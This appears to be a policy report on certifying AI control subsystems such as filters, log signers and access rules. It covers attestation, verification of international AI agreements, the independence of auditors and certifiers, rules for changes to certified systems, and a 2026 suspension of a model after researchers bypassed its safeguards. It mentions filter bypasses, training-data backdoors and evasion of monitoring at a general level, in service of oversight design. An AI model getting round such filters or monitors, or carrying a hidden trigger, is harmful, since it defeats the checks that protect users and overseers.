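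*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits when the parties trust only cryptography, sampling for services with heavy traffic, and enclaves when everyone trusts the chip manufacturer. A control subsystem could combine these methods by running the access checks and filters in enclaves all the time and using proofs or re-runs of a small sample for some protection against a broken enclave.

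### Designs for rival states

Governments that distrust each other will not accept a report signed with a key that the other side's manufacturer installed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the problem into two. Inspectors must check that declared work follows the rules, and they must also make sure that there is no undeclared work. The paper proposes six layers of evidence:

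- security features in the AI chips themselves;
- network taps, which record the data passing between chips;
- sensors, such as power meters, that show how hard the chips are working;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

The layers are meant to fail independently. A state that could forge a chip's signature would still have to match its electricity use to the false records and keep hundreds of engineers quiet. The three layers that rely on people could start almost immediately, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

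*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, gives a similar timetable, estimating that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. One of its plans requires simple verification hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and can use to examine secret material. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that states could train large models across many small sites and would use AI for military secrets. Even so, five years is long compared with the few months companies take to replace their best models.

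Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a guard next to each AI chip. A secure processor in a tamper-resistant case would inspect the data going in and out and block work that broke the agreed rules. They are called "flexible" because the parties could later change the rules together without replacing the hardware. Because a FlexHEG could stop a violation before it happened, it is the closest of these designs to a certified control subsystem. The Trustless Computing Association sought funding for this kind of work in 2024. Baker and colleagues group FlexHEGs with network taps and note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. They also warn that a device that can enforce rules can be abused, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

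Cankaya thinks rival states should largely give up on building complex chips that both can trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can also sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no visible parts. Citizens watching the production line, as the Trustless Computing Association proposes, would be very unlikely to notice. Gloria Z is somewhat more hopeful because some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, already contain security chips with public designs, but she agrees that outsiders can see little of how factories make them. The nuclear experience is a reason to limit any jointly trusted chip to something as simple as a log signer.

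Cankaya's own design, in which each side brings its own computers, works in four steps:

1. Taps on the data centre's cables hash everything that enters or leaves, and only the hashes go to the inspecting state.
2. That state later picks hashes at random, and the host has to produce the original data.
3. In a sealed room inside the data centre, at least three computers re-run the work. The host trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
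4. A short result leaves the room only if all the computers agree.

Simple glass splitters copy each outgoing signal, so the host can confirm that the inspectors' equipment sends only what the parties agreed. Both sides can examine the glass under a microscope, which they cannot usefully do with a modern processor. For the re-run, the inspectors can even use fast commercial chips that they do not trust. They give such a chip the question without the host's answer, so a sabotaged chip does not have the result it would need to fake.

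The design is still a draft. Nobody has built the whole system, and some parts, such as a hard-wired device that removes hidden signals from network traffic at full speed, do not exist yet. The parties would also have to decide what a failed check means. If harmless faults cause one check in 1,000 to fail, an inspector who makes 3,000 checks a day will see about three failures daily. Treating each one as cheating would soon wreck a treaty, but ignoring them would let a cheat blame violations on faults. Cankaya wants tests to establish the normal fault rate in advance, and an agreed procedure for investigating any failures above that rate.

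### Letting outsiders ask their own questions

Private access lets outsiders study data or models that they never see. Typically, a researcher writes a program using invented data in the same format as the real data. The company approves the program and runs it on the real data, and only the result leaves its systems. *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* describes a plan by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to test this method with Twitter (now X). The announcement sets out aims and reports no findings about Twitter's feed. OpenMined later took the approach to LinkedIn and Dailymotion through the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against online extremism.

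OpenMined has also worked on testing AI models inside enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues credit it with an early example but say that its method lacked generality and its results were hard to reproduce. In their own prototype, they try to fix the second problem by publishing the software and the hashes, so that anyone can rebuild the test environment.

As with data requests under the Digital Services Act, the company still supplies the data, so it could run a correct program on records from which it had removed the worst cases. Requiring the company to commit to its data in advance would make this harder. If TikTok had to publish a hash of each day's viewing records at midnight, it could not secretly alter March's records after hearing a researcher's question in June, though it could still omit records before publishing each day's hash.

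### A valid proof of an unsafe system

None of these techniques shows that the committed system is safe. Suppose an auditor approves a filter without discovering an odd phrasing that always defeats it. Even if the operator then publishes the right hash, every chip signs a genuine report and 3,000 re-runs match, anyone who knows the phrasing can still get past the filter.

Proofs of training have the same weakness. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their method does not protect against poisoned data. If someone hides examples in the training data that teach a model to obey a secret command, the operator can still prove that it trained the model correctly on those data. Likewise, attestation can show that a service runs a particular program, even if that program sends every conversation to an advertiser. Gloria Z stresses that someone still has to read the program to find out whether it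 follows the policy.

Rules can also be wrong even when everybody keeps them. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could prove it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, but this would not show whether the limit prevents the danger it was meant to.

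## Who certifies, who pays and who checks the certifier

Cryptography can show that an operator is running the filter a certifier approved, but people still have to decide whether the filter deserves approval. Their decision may depend on who appointed them, who pays them and what happens to them if they are wrong. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the certifier | Who pays | Who answers for a mistake | Example |
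|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | The company | The company | The auditor, mainly to its client | Audits under the Digital Services Act |
| Accredited private body under public supervision | The company, from an approved list, or the supervisor | The company, directly or through a common fund | The private body, which can also lose its accreditation | Pollution audits in Gujarat, India |
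| Government agency | The law | Taxpayers or the industry | The state, within limits that it sets itself | Aircraft certification in the United States |
| Intergovernmental body | Member states | Member states | The body, to its members | Chemical weapons inspections |

A company that hires its own auditor can replace it, as X did after a critical report. Accreditation means a public authority has checked the auditor's competence, but an accredited auditor may still be lenient with a client that could hire it again.

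Injured people can sometimes sue a private certifier. In 2021 a Paris appeal court upheld a finding that the German company TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in certifying the maker of breast implants that contained industrial silicone. Suing a public certifier is harder. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people could not sue the federal government over how its aviation regulator had chosen to check aircraft designs. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so although an intergovernmental certifier might be the easiest kind for rival states to accept, it might also be the hardest for anyone else to hold to account.

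### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each factory originally chose and paid. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate from the regulator, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports. The Digital Services Act also limits how long an auditor can audit the same company, though it allows ten years in a row.

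Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
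3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned more.

The fixed fee was 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

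The table compares what auditors reported with what the rechecks found near the end of the experiment. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

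The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* translates into a 28% cut in emissions. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, so the others had less reason to cut pollution. The estimated drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings,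 the effect fell by nearly half, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The researchers doubt that some of the other changes would work alone. For example, a central pool would not stop factories from picking a lenient auditor if they could still choose their own.

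Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state, using software that leaves no choice to the regulator or the auditor. The regulator was willing and had good evidence, yet the reforms it approved in 2012 came into force only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that supported the study.

An AI regulator could copy much of this system. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign auditors and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests without warning. If an auditor invented results for ten tests, and each had a 20% chance of a recheck, the auditor would have about an 11% chance of escaping every recheck. Repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit might add roughly $200,000 to its cost.

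Two differences would make the system less effective for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas few organisations can examine a frontier developer. If only three could, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting the one it preferred. A judgement about whether a feed endangers elections is also much harder for a second team to repeat than a measurement of soot or a count of the requests that bypassed a monitor. Rechecks would therefore work best for narrow claims about components.

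### Boeing as its own certifier

A government agency may delegate much of its checking to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises units inside aircraft manufacturers to do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees in such a unit have a conflict of interest because they represent the FAA but work for Boeing. Oracle has a similar conflict because it both part-owns and reviews TikTok's American business.

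Boeing's 737 MAX included new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* shows how the delegated system failed to pass warnings to the FAA. In 2016 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. They dismissed his concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not tell the FAA. A Boeing pilot in a simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result catastrophic.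 Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA either, and no rule required it to.

Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. It did not classify the system as safety-critical, a label that would have brought more scrutiny. In 2013, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would help Boeing avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. An AI company could similarly describe wide new permissions for its agents as a minor update to an approved system, so the certifier should decide for itself which changes are minor.

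Claims Journal (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS and questioned whether employees who worked for the FAA had faced undue pressure. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that managers had ignored warnings from specialist engineers.

Government employees faced pressure too. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43% of FAA respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry, and 49% did not expect the agency to address safety concerns. Replacing Boeing's representatives with civil servants would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

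The rules were also inadequate. Good Morning America quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". A fully independent certifier applying the same rules to the same information might also have approved it.

Delegation also has defenders. According to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, a panel of outside experts wanted changes but considered the system effective and warned against dismantling it. The panel credited it with contributing significantly to the world's safest aviation system. The panel was judging a system that had certified many other aircraft, so the two crashes do not refute its conclusion.

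A recent comparison suggests that a regulator can delegate the certification of finished aircraft. The FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whoever issued the certificates. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the agency then restored Boeing's authority after an eight-month review.

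The comparison covered only the last step of production, in which an inspector confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to fly and matches the approved design. It provides no evidence about delegating approval of the design, which is where MCAS went wrong. An AI regulator could use the same division and let the company's own staff check that each server runs the approved filter, with occasional outside rechecks, but outsiders should decide whether to approve the filter.

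### Public and private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where an accident could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, and auditors needed expensive tests or secret information. Private auditors tended to do more where many products needed checking and the risks were lower, as with radio devices.

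The proposal for AI assigns each check first by how critical it is, then by who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. Public employees, or experts appointed by a public body, would carry out tests that need access to a model's internals or could reveal dangerous information. Private firms would check how a company is governed, most of its security and how its models perform in standard tests. The public body would accredit these firms and penalise poor work.

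This division would also suit control subsystems. A list of successful attacks on a filter for questions about viruses is dangerous, so a public body should probably test such filters. An accredited private laboratory could examine a log signer whose code is public, and a second laboratory could repeat part of the examination.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because Stein and colleagues looked at who does the auditing, not how well it works. They place aviation among the industries with the most public involvement, yet the FAA approved the 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes.

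### Citizens in the server room

The Trustless Computing Association wants ordinary citizens to watch the experts. Its rules are unusually specific:

- Anyone may inspect the source code and chip designs of critical parts without signing a nondisclosure agreement, and may test a copy of the server room for the marginal cost of access.

- Nobody can administer the servers remotely. Opening a server room requires the presence and approval of at least five randomly chosen citizens, together with a lawyer and two system administrators. At least ten more citizens take part in the approval by video.
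- Five trained citizens and about three technicians watch the six to eight most critical phases of chip fabrication.
- Each service keeps its sensitive data in at least three countries, one or more of them outside the others' military or intelligence alliance.

Public designs are the most useful of these requirements, because they let outsiders check the certifier's technical work as well as the operator's. But the association also wants expert reviewers to report flaws only to the certifier. This would keep criminals from learning about the flaws, but it would also help a careless certifier hide a warning it ignored. The certifier could reduce this risk by publishing every report after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

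The association also requires expert review in proportion to complexity, but it does not say how to measure complexity. Going from ten components to 20 doubles the work if reviewers count components, but more than quadruples it if they count the pairs that might interact, which rise from 45 to 190. A company would prefer to count components because the amount of review would grow more slowly.

The rules for server rooms would be impractical for a whole frontier data centre. If staff at a site with 100,000 AI chips had to enter 20 times a day to replace parts, with five citizens present each time, the site would need 36,500 citizen visits a year. A small room containing only the log signer and the keys for approving updates might open once a month, which would require 60 citizen visits a year. The association also wants server rooms to have large glass fronts on busy city streets, which is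 possible for a small room but hardly for a building that uses as much power as a town.

Citizens could help prevent some kinds of tampering. They can notice an unexpected visitor, an unlisted device or an administrator who skips a step, and the rules let them record everything and request a copy of the code before and after each session. Selecting them at random also makes bribery difficult. If one person in ten would take a bribe, the chance that all five citizens would is one in 100,000.

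An attacker does not need to bribe people who cannot see the attack, such as a change to a chip's chemistry or a few malicious lines of code. Experts could later examine a copy of the code, but they would have to trust the equipment that copied it. The association wants all monitoring equipment to meet its standard, so the first certified factory would need equipment from an earlier certified factory, and there would be none. The first factory would have to start with equipment that it checked in some other way.

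Giving each citizen a veto can also cause delays. If one person in 20 would refuse a legitimate request out of confusion or caution, about 23% of visits would fail. That may be tolerable for routine maintenance, but not for an urgent security patch. The association also wants citizens to be liable for gravely negligent mistakes, which could discourage sensible people from serving.

The rules on destroying data are hard to reconcile with those on keys. In an emergency, a large enough majority of the citizens present could order the immediate destruction of everything in the room, and the data would survive in the other countries. But the keys are split so that an attacker needs the parts held in all three countries, so destroying one part would make the surviving data unreadable. Requiring only two parts would make it safe to lose one room, but an attacker would then have to defeat only two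 governments. The association would have to choose between these designs or keep extra copies of the key parts, which would also need protection.

Finding three suitable countries would also be difficult. The rules exclude any country that, by law or known practice, seriously punishes people for refusing government demands they believe are improper. Five randomly chosen citizens in China or Russia probably could not turn away the security services without consequences. At least one country must also be outside the others' alliance. A neutral country with strong courts might qualify, but a site there would not show China or Russia that its own experts controlled part of the system.

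### Three rivals or none

An even stricter rule suspends the applications of the United States, China and Israel, which the association calls the current cyber superpowers, until all three have applied. This is meant to stop any one of them from joining before the others and shaping the body to suit itself.

The rule would give Israel, the United States and China each a veto over the others' membership. If each had a 50% chance of applying, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three would apply. In practice, one application might encourage the others, but a government could also stay out to block a rival. Israel could keep out the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Without those two countries, the body could still certify products for its members, but it would have little power over the companies whose controls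 matter most.

Past treaties suggest that Washington and Beijing might not want such a body anyway. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two parties, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution in 47% of cases, because hundreds of states cannot easily coordinate inspections of one another. A common institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

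An intergovernmental certifier would still have to act against powerful members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have generally not demanded special inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing patterns should trigger inspections automatically. A certifier of control subsystems could similarly open an investigation whenever an operator failed to produce a record that matched a published hash. No government would then have to make the accusation, though a powerful one could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

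### The dispute over lawful access

Under the association's plan for lawful access to users' data, citizens and a legal expert in the server room would check requests from domestic authorities. A board of 15 recognised experts in international law, civil rights and public security would decide on those from foreign authorities. The system would also limit the number of users whose data anyone could extract in a given period.

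Many security researchers consider any built-in access dangerous. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, responded to American and British officials who wanted a way into encrypted messages. The 15 authors, who include pioneers of modern cryptography, identified three general problems:

- Secure systems delete each temporary key after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages. Built-in access would require somebody to keep a way to read them.
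- Access features make software more complex, and engineers find them hard to test because police normally use them in secret.
- Whoever holds the keys becomes an attractive target. Chinese hackers had already broken into a Google database that listed people under surveillance.

They also saw no good way to decide which governments should qualify for access. If a British company's app has users in China, Chinese police may demand the same access as British police.

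The Trustless Computing Association replies, borrowing the researchers' image, that the weaknesses states secretly maintain in IT products already leave the keys under the doormat. Its design also addresses part of the third problem. Abelson and colleagues wrote that engineers normally protect very valuable keys by splitting them or storing them offline, but that the police demand for rapid access would make this impractical. The association would split the keys and store them offline, accepting slower access.

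This makes the association's plan safer than the ones the researchers criticised, but it does not answer their other objections. The system would still have to keep keys that it could otherwise delete, and a board of 15 would still have to judge requests from governments with very different ideas of what counts as a crime. Police looking for a kidnapped child might find the process too slow and demand a faster one. The association also has no evidence that states would give up their secret methods in return.

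Control subsystems could avoid much of the dispute over access to encrypted messages, because investigators mainly need to trust the logs, not read everyone's private messages. Authorities should never have the key that signs log entries, since anyone who had it could forge evidence. A certifier could therefore require tamper-evident logs without requiring a new way to read encrypted conversations. Existing courts could decide who may see the stored records.

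### A board to set audit standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to set and update the rules for how auditors work, much as accounting boards issue guidance when companies invent new kinds of transaction. They argue that a fixed standard soon becomes outdated, noting that ChatGPT gained new underlying models and new ways of handling images in less than a year.

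The board would require auditors to examine how a company develops its systems and treats safety, as well as the finished product. Auditors would report serious failures even if the company fixed them during the audit. They could sign confidentiality agreements, but the agreements would be public, so readers would know what kinds of information an auditor could not reveal. A public agreement would have been useful in METR's early review for OpenAI, when the company had to approve METR's public account.

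Manheim and colleagues want companies, auditors, governments and the public to take part, but they leave the board's structure and funding to a future coalition. Those decisions would determine the board's independence. If AI companies supplied most of the money and the technical experts, they could weaken a standard before any auditor applied it. A levy set by law would be safer than voluntary contributions, because a company could not withdraw its money after a decision it disliked.

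The proposal also leaves open whether the board would accredit auditors. A standard does little if nobody checks whether auditors follow it, as Gujarat's old system showed. In the United States, one organisation sets accounting standards, and another, which Congress created in 2002, decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. AI would probably need both functions, and a body that checks auditors should not depend on them for its income.

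### Staff and salaries

Each of these arrangements needs people who understand the systems well enough to challenge the engineers who built them. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large economy such as the United States may need hundreds of audit staff. Testing for a single threat could require up to a dozen people, so testing six developers for five threats at the same time might require as many as 360. The researchers call their estimate rough, and they based it on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so today's needs may be greater.

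International inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Arms control inspectorates could recruit from fields with few private employers, but an AI inspector could often take a much better-paid job at a company she had just inspected. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years of service, and already loses experienced people as a result.

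Closing the pay gap would be expensive, but the industry could afford it. Hiring 100 engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with about $10.5 million at the middle of the inspectors' pay range. That $50 million is 0.2% of the industry's $25 billion in 2024. Most governments would find it hard to pay inspectors several times as much as their managers, so a regulator might instead borrow engineers from AI companies. That would fill posts quickly, but the engineers would expect to return to the companies they were inspecting or to those companies' rivals.

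A certifier can also manage with fewer highly paid specialists if it keeps its certificates narrow. Checking a log signer or an access rule requires good security engineers, who work in many industries. The rarest experts could then concentrate on attacking filters and studying models. At the US Food and Drug Administration, technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams, which suggests that a public body can build deep expertise if its work is well defined and its funding is secure.

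## When a certificate lapses or is withdrawn

If a certifier takes three months to review an AI service or feed that changes every week, the operator will have released about 13 updates before the certificate arrives. A certificate tied to the hash of one version lapses at the first update, even if that update only corrects a spelling mistake. If the certificate is tied to the product's name instead, it never lapses and may end up describing a system that no longer exists. Regulators of other products have found intermediate approaches.

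### Which changes need fresh approval

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the law's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. EU guidance on product rules lets companies skip retesting anything the change does not affect.

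This definition gives companies a reason to describe their plans broadly. A provider that listed "any threshold between 0 and 1" in its first assessment could later argue that it had planned for every setting. Schnurr, who wrote for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, wants the rule to exclude routine updates. He also suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one.

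The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to an AI medical device in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer's plan should have three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

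In one of the FDA's examples, software highlights possible cancers in medical images. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the software faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application. A version for a different dose of the imaging drug does need one, because the plan did not include that change. The agency advises manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test, which makes it hard to get approval for a plan that covers everything.

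In aviation, the size of a change determines which safety standards apply. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) lets a manufacturer keep to older standards for changes that are "not significant", but a "significant" change must generally meet the latest ones. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. A "substantial" change is so extensive that the aircraft needs a new certificate. The manufacturer proposes a category, and the FAA decides whether it is correct.

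The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency introduced its changed product rule in 2000 because small changes had added up to significant differences from the original aircraft. Even under this rule, the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a changed version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. After two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law that led to a review. The FAA's Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) then recommended clearer wording that would require anyone judging whether a change is significant to account for all relevant design changes since the baseline version.

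A filter could drift in the same way. If each weekly version may miss up to 2% more dangerous requests than the one before, the filter could miss 2.8 times as many after a year (1.02⁵²). No single update would look alarming, because a test with 10,000 requests cannot distinguish a filter that misses five on average from one that misses 5.1. The certifier should compare each new version with the one it certified rather than with the previous week's.

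### A threshold, a model and a ranking objective

None of these three regimes was designed for control subsystems. Schnurr points out that general-purpose AI systems have no first assessment to compare a change against, and the largest feeds are outside the AI Act's high-risk class. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models repeat their risk management before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A certificate would provide the missing first assessment. The table shows how each approach would probably treat three common changes.

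| Change | EU test | Medical device plan | Aviation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks requests that score 0.60 or more, instead of 0.50 | Substantial if unplanned and the filter no longer performs as required | No new approval if the plan includes the range and the filter passes its tests | Probably not significant |
| A more capable model behind the same controls | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance | New approval, unless the plan covers that specific change | Significant if the certifier had assumed a weaker model |
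| A feed ranks posts by users' stated satisfaction instead of viewing time | Substantial if it changes the intended purpose | New approval, unless the plan includes it | Probably significant |

The new threshold is the easiest to check because the certifier can apply it to the scores recorded in the original tests, without running the filter again. Suppose the filter missed four of 10,000 dangerous requests in those tests, which supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If it would have missed nine at the new threshold, its measured rate is still below one in 1,000, but the certifier can claim with the same confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1.6 in 1,000. The certifier would then have to run more tests or refuse the change. It could also approve a range of thresholds in advance, with limits on both missed requests and false alarms.

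Replacing the model affects some controls more than others. A formally verified rule that stops agents from writing outside approved folders works with any model, provided that the tools stay the same. An output filter may do worse, because the new model may phrase dangerous answers in new ways that the filter misses. An input filter may work as well as before and still offer less protection. Suppose it misses 100 dangerous requests a day. If the old model gave useful help with 5% of them and the new one can help with half, the number of dangerous requests that get useful help rises from five a day to 50. The folder rule's certificate could therefore continue, but the filters' certificates would need at least a partial review.

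Whether a certificate remains valid under a new ranking objective depends on what it guarantees. If it covers only who may change the ranking and whether the system logs each change, it remains valid after an authorised and logged change, however much the feed changes for users. If it also covers harm to teenagers, the certifier would need new evidence. A slow review could then delay an improvement, such as the change the European Commission suggested, that TikTok stop using viewing time. A trial on a small random group of users would provide some evidence quickly, though not about effects on society.

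### Watching the system between reviews

The FDA expects a change plan to include monitoring and to specify what would trigger a new evaluation. To monitor a filter, a certifier could send the same secret set of dangerous requests through the live service each week and have people judge a fresh random sample of real traffic. If results on the secret set get worse, the system has probably changed, while if only the results on real traffic get worse, people are probably using the system differently. The certifier would have to replace some of the requests regularly to keep the set secret.

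For a feed, it could track changes to the ranking formula, manual promotions of posts and gaps in the log. Failed updates are also worth counting, because an operator that often has to restore an old version is probably not testing new ones properly.

Some failures are discovered only through incidents. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York will allow 72 hours from 1 January 2027. If 10,000 people a day each use a newly published phrasing once to get past a filter, they could send 30,000 requests within New York's deadline and 150,000 within California's. The reports go to state authorities, so a certifier should require developers to send it a copy at the same time, and should mark the certificate as under review while it investigates.

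These deadlines cannot replace routine monitoring, because they do not cover feeds and apply only to serious events. A filter whose miss rate slowly doubles may never produce a reportable incident. Evidence can also be lost before a report is due. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attacks. If staff discover an attack 20 days after it happened, a report under the 15-day rule is due on day 35, when the data may already have been deleted. A certifier should require operators to preserve relevant records as soon as they suspect an incident.

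### The withdrawal of June 2026

A private certifier can refuse or withdraw its certificate, but it cannot shut down a service. In the United States, Just Security argues that even the president could not have required permits for AI models without authority from Congress. The executive order of 2 June 2026 accordingly called only for a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to force two models off the market.

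Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strict filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no specific details of the danger. The company had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

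Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to a partial ban by suspending both models for everyone. A certifier could test in advance whether an operator can suspend one model, feature or group of customers without stopping everything else, though checking nationality would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the capability was not unique. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort" after hours of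 asking the company to cooperate. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's account.

A written standard would have given the two sides something definite to argue about. Anthropic makes its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still cannot get the dangerous ones through. The company considers the Amazon technique a minor breach of this safety margin. The technique would have violated a certificate guaranteeing that the filter would stop every request to find vulnerabilities, but not one recording only that testers had found no general way past the filter.

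The process of restoring access was just as unclear, and nobody published a pass mark that other developers could aim for. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure doesn't cover other techniques. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

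The same uncertainty soon affected OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The voluntary framework has not made the rules clearer. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finished it in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unpublished in October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

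### Criteria for an emergency order

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but argues that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases, since no company's filters are perfect. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that would rate a bypass on four points:

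- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could find it.

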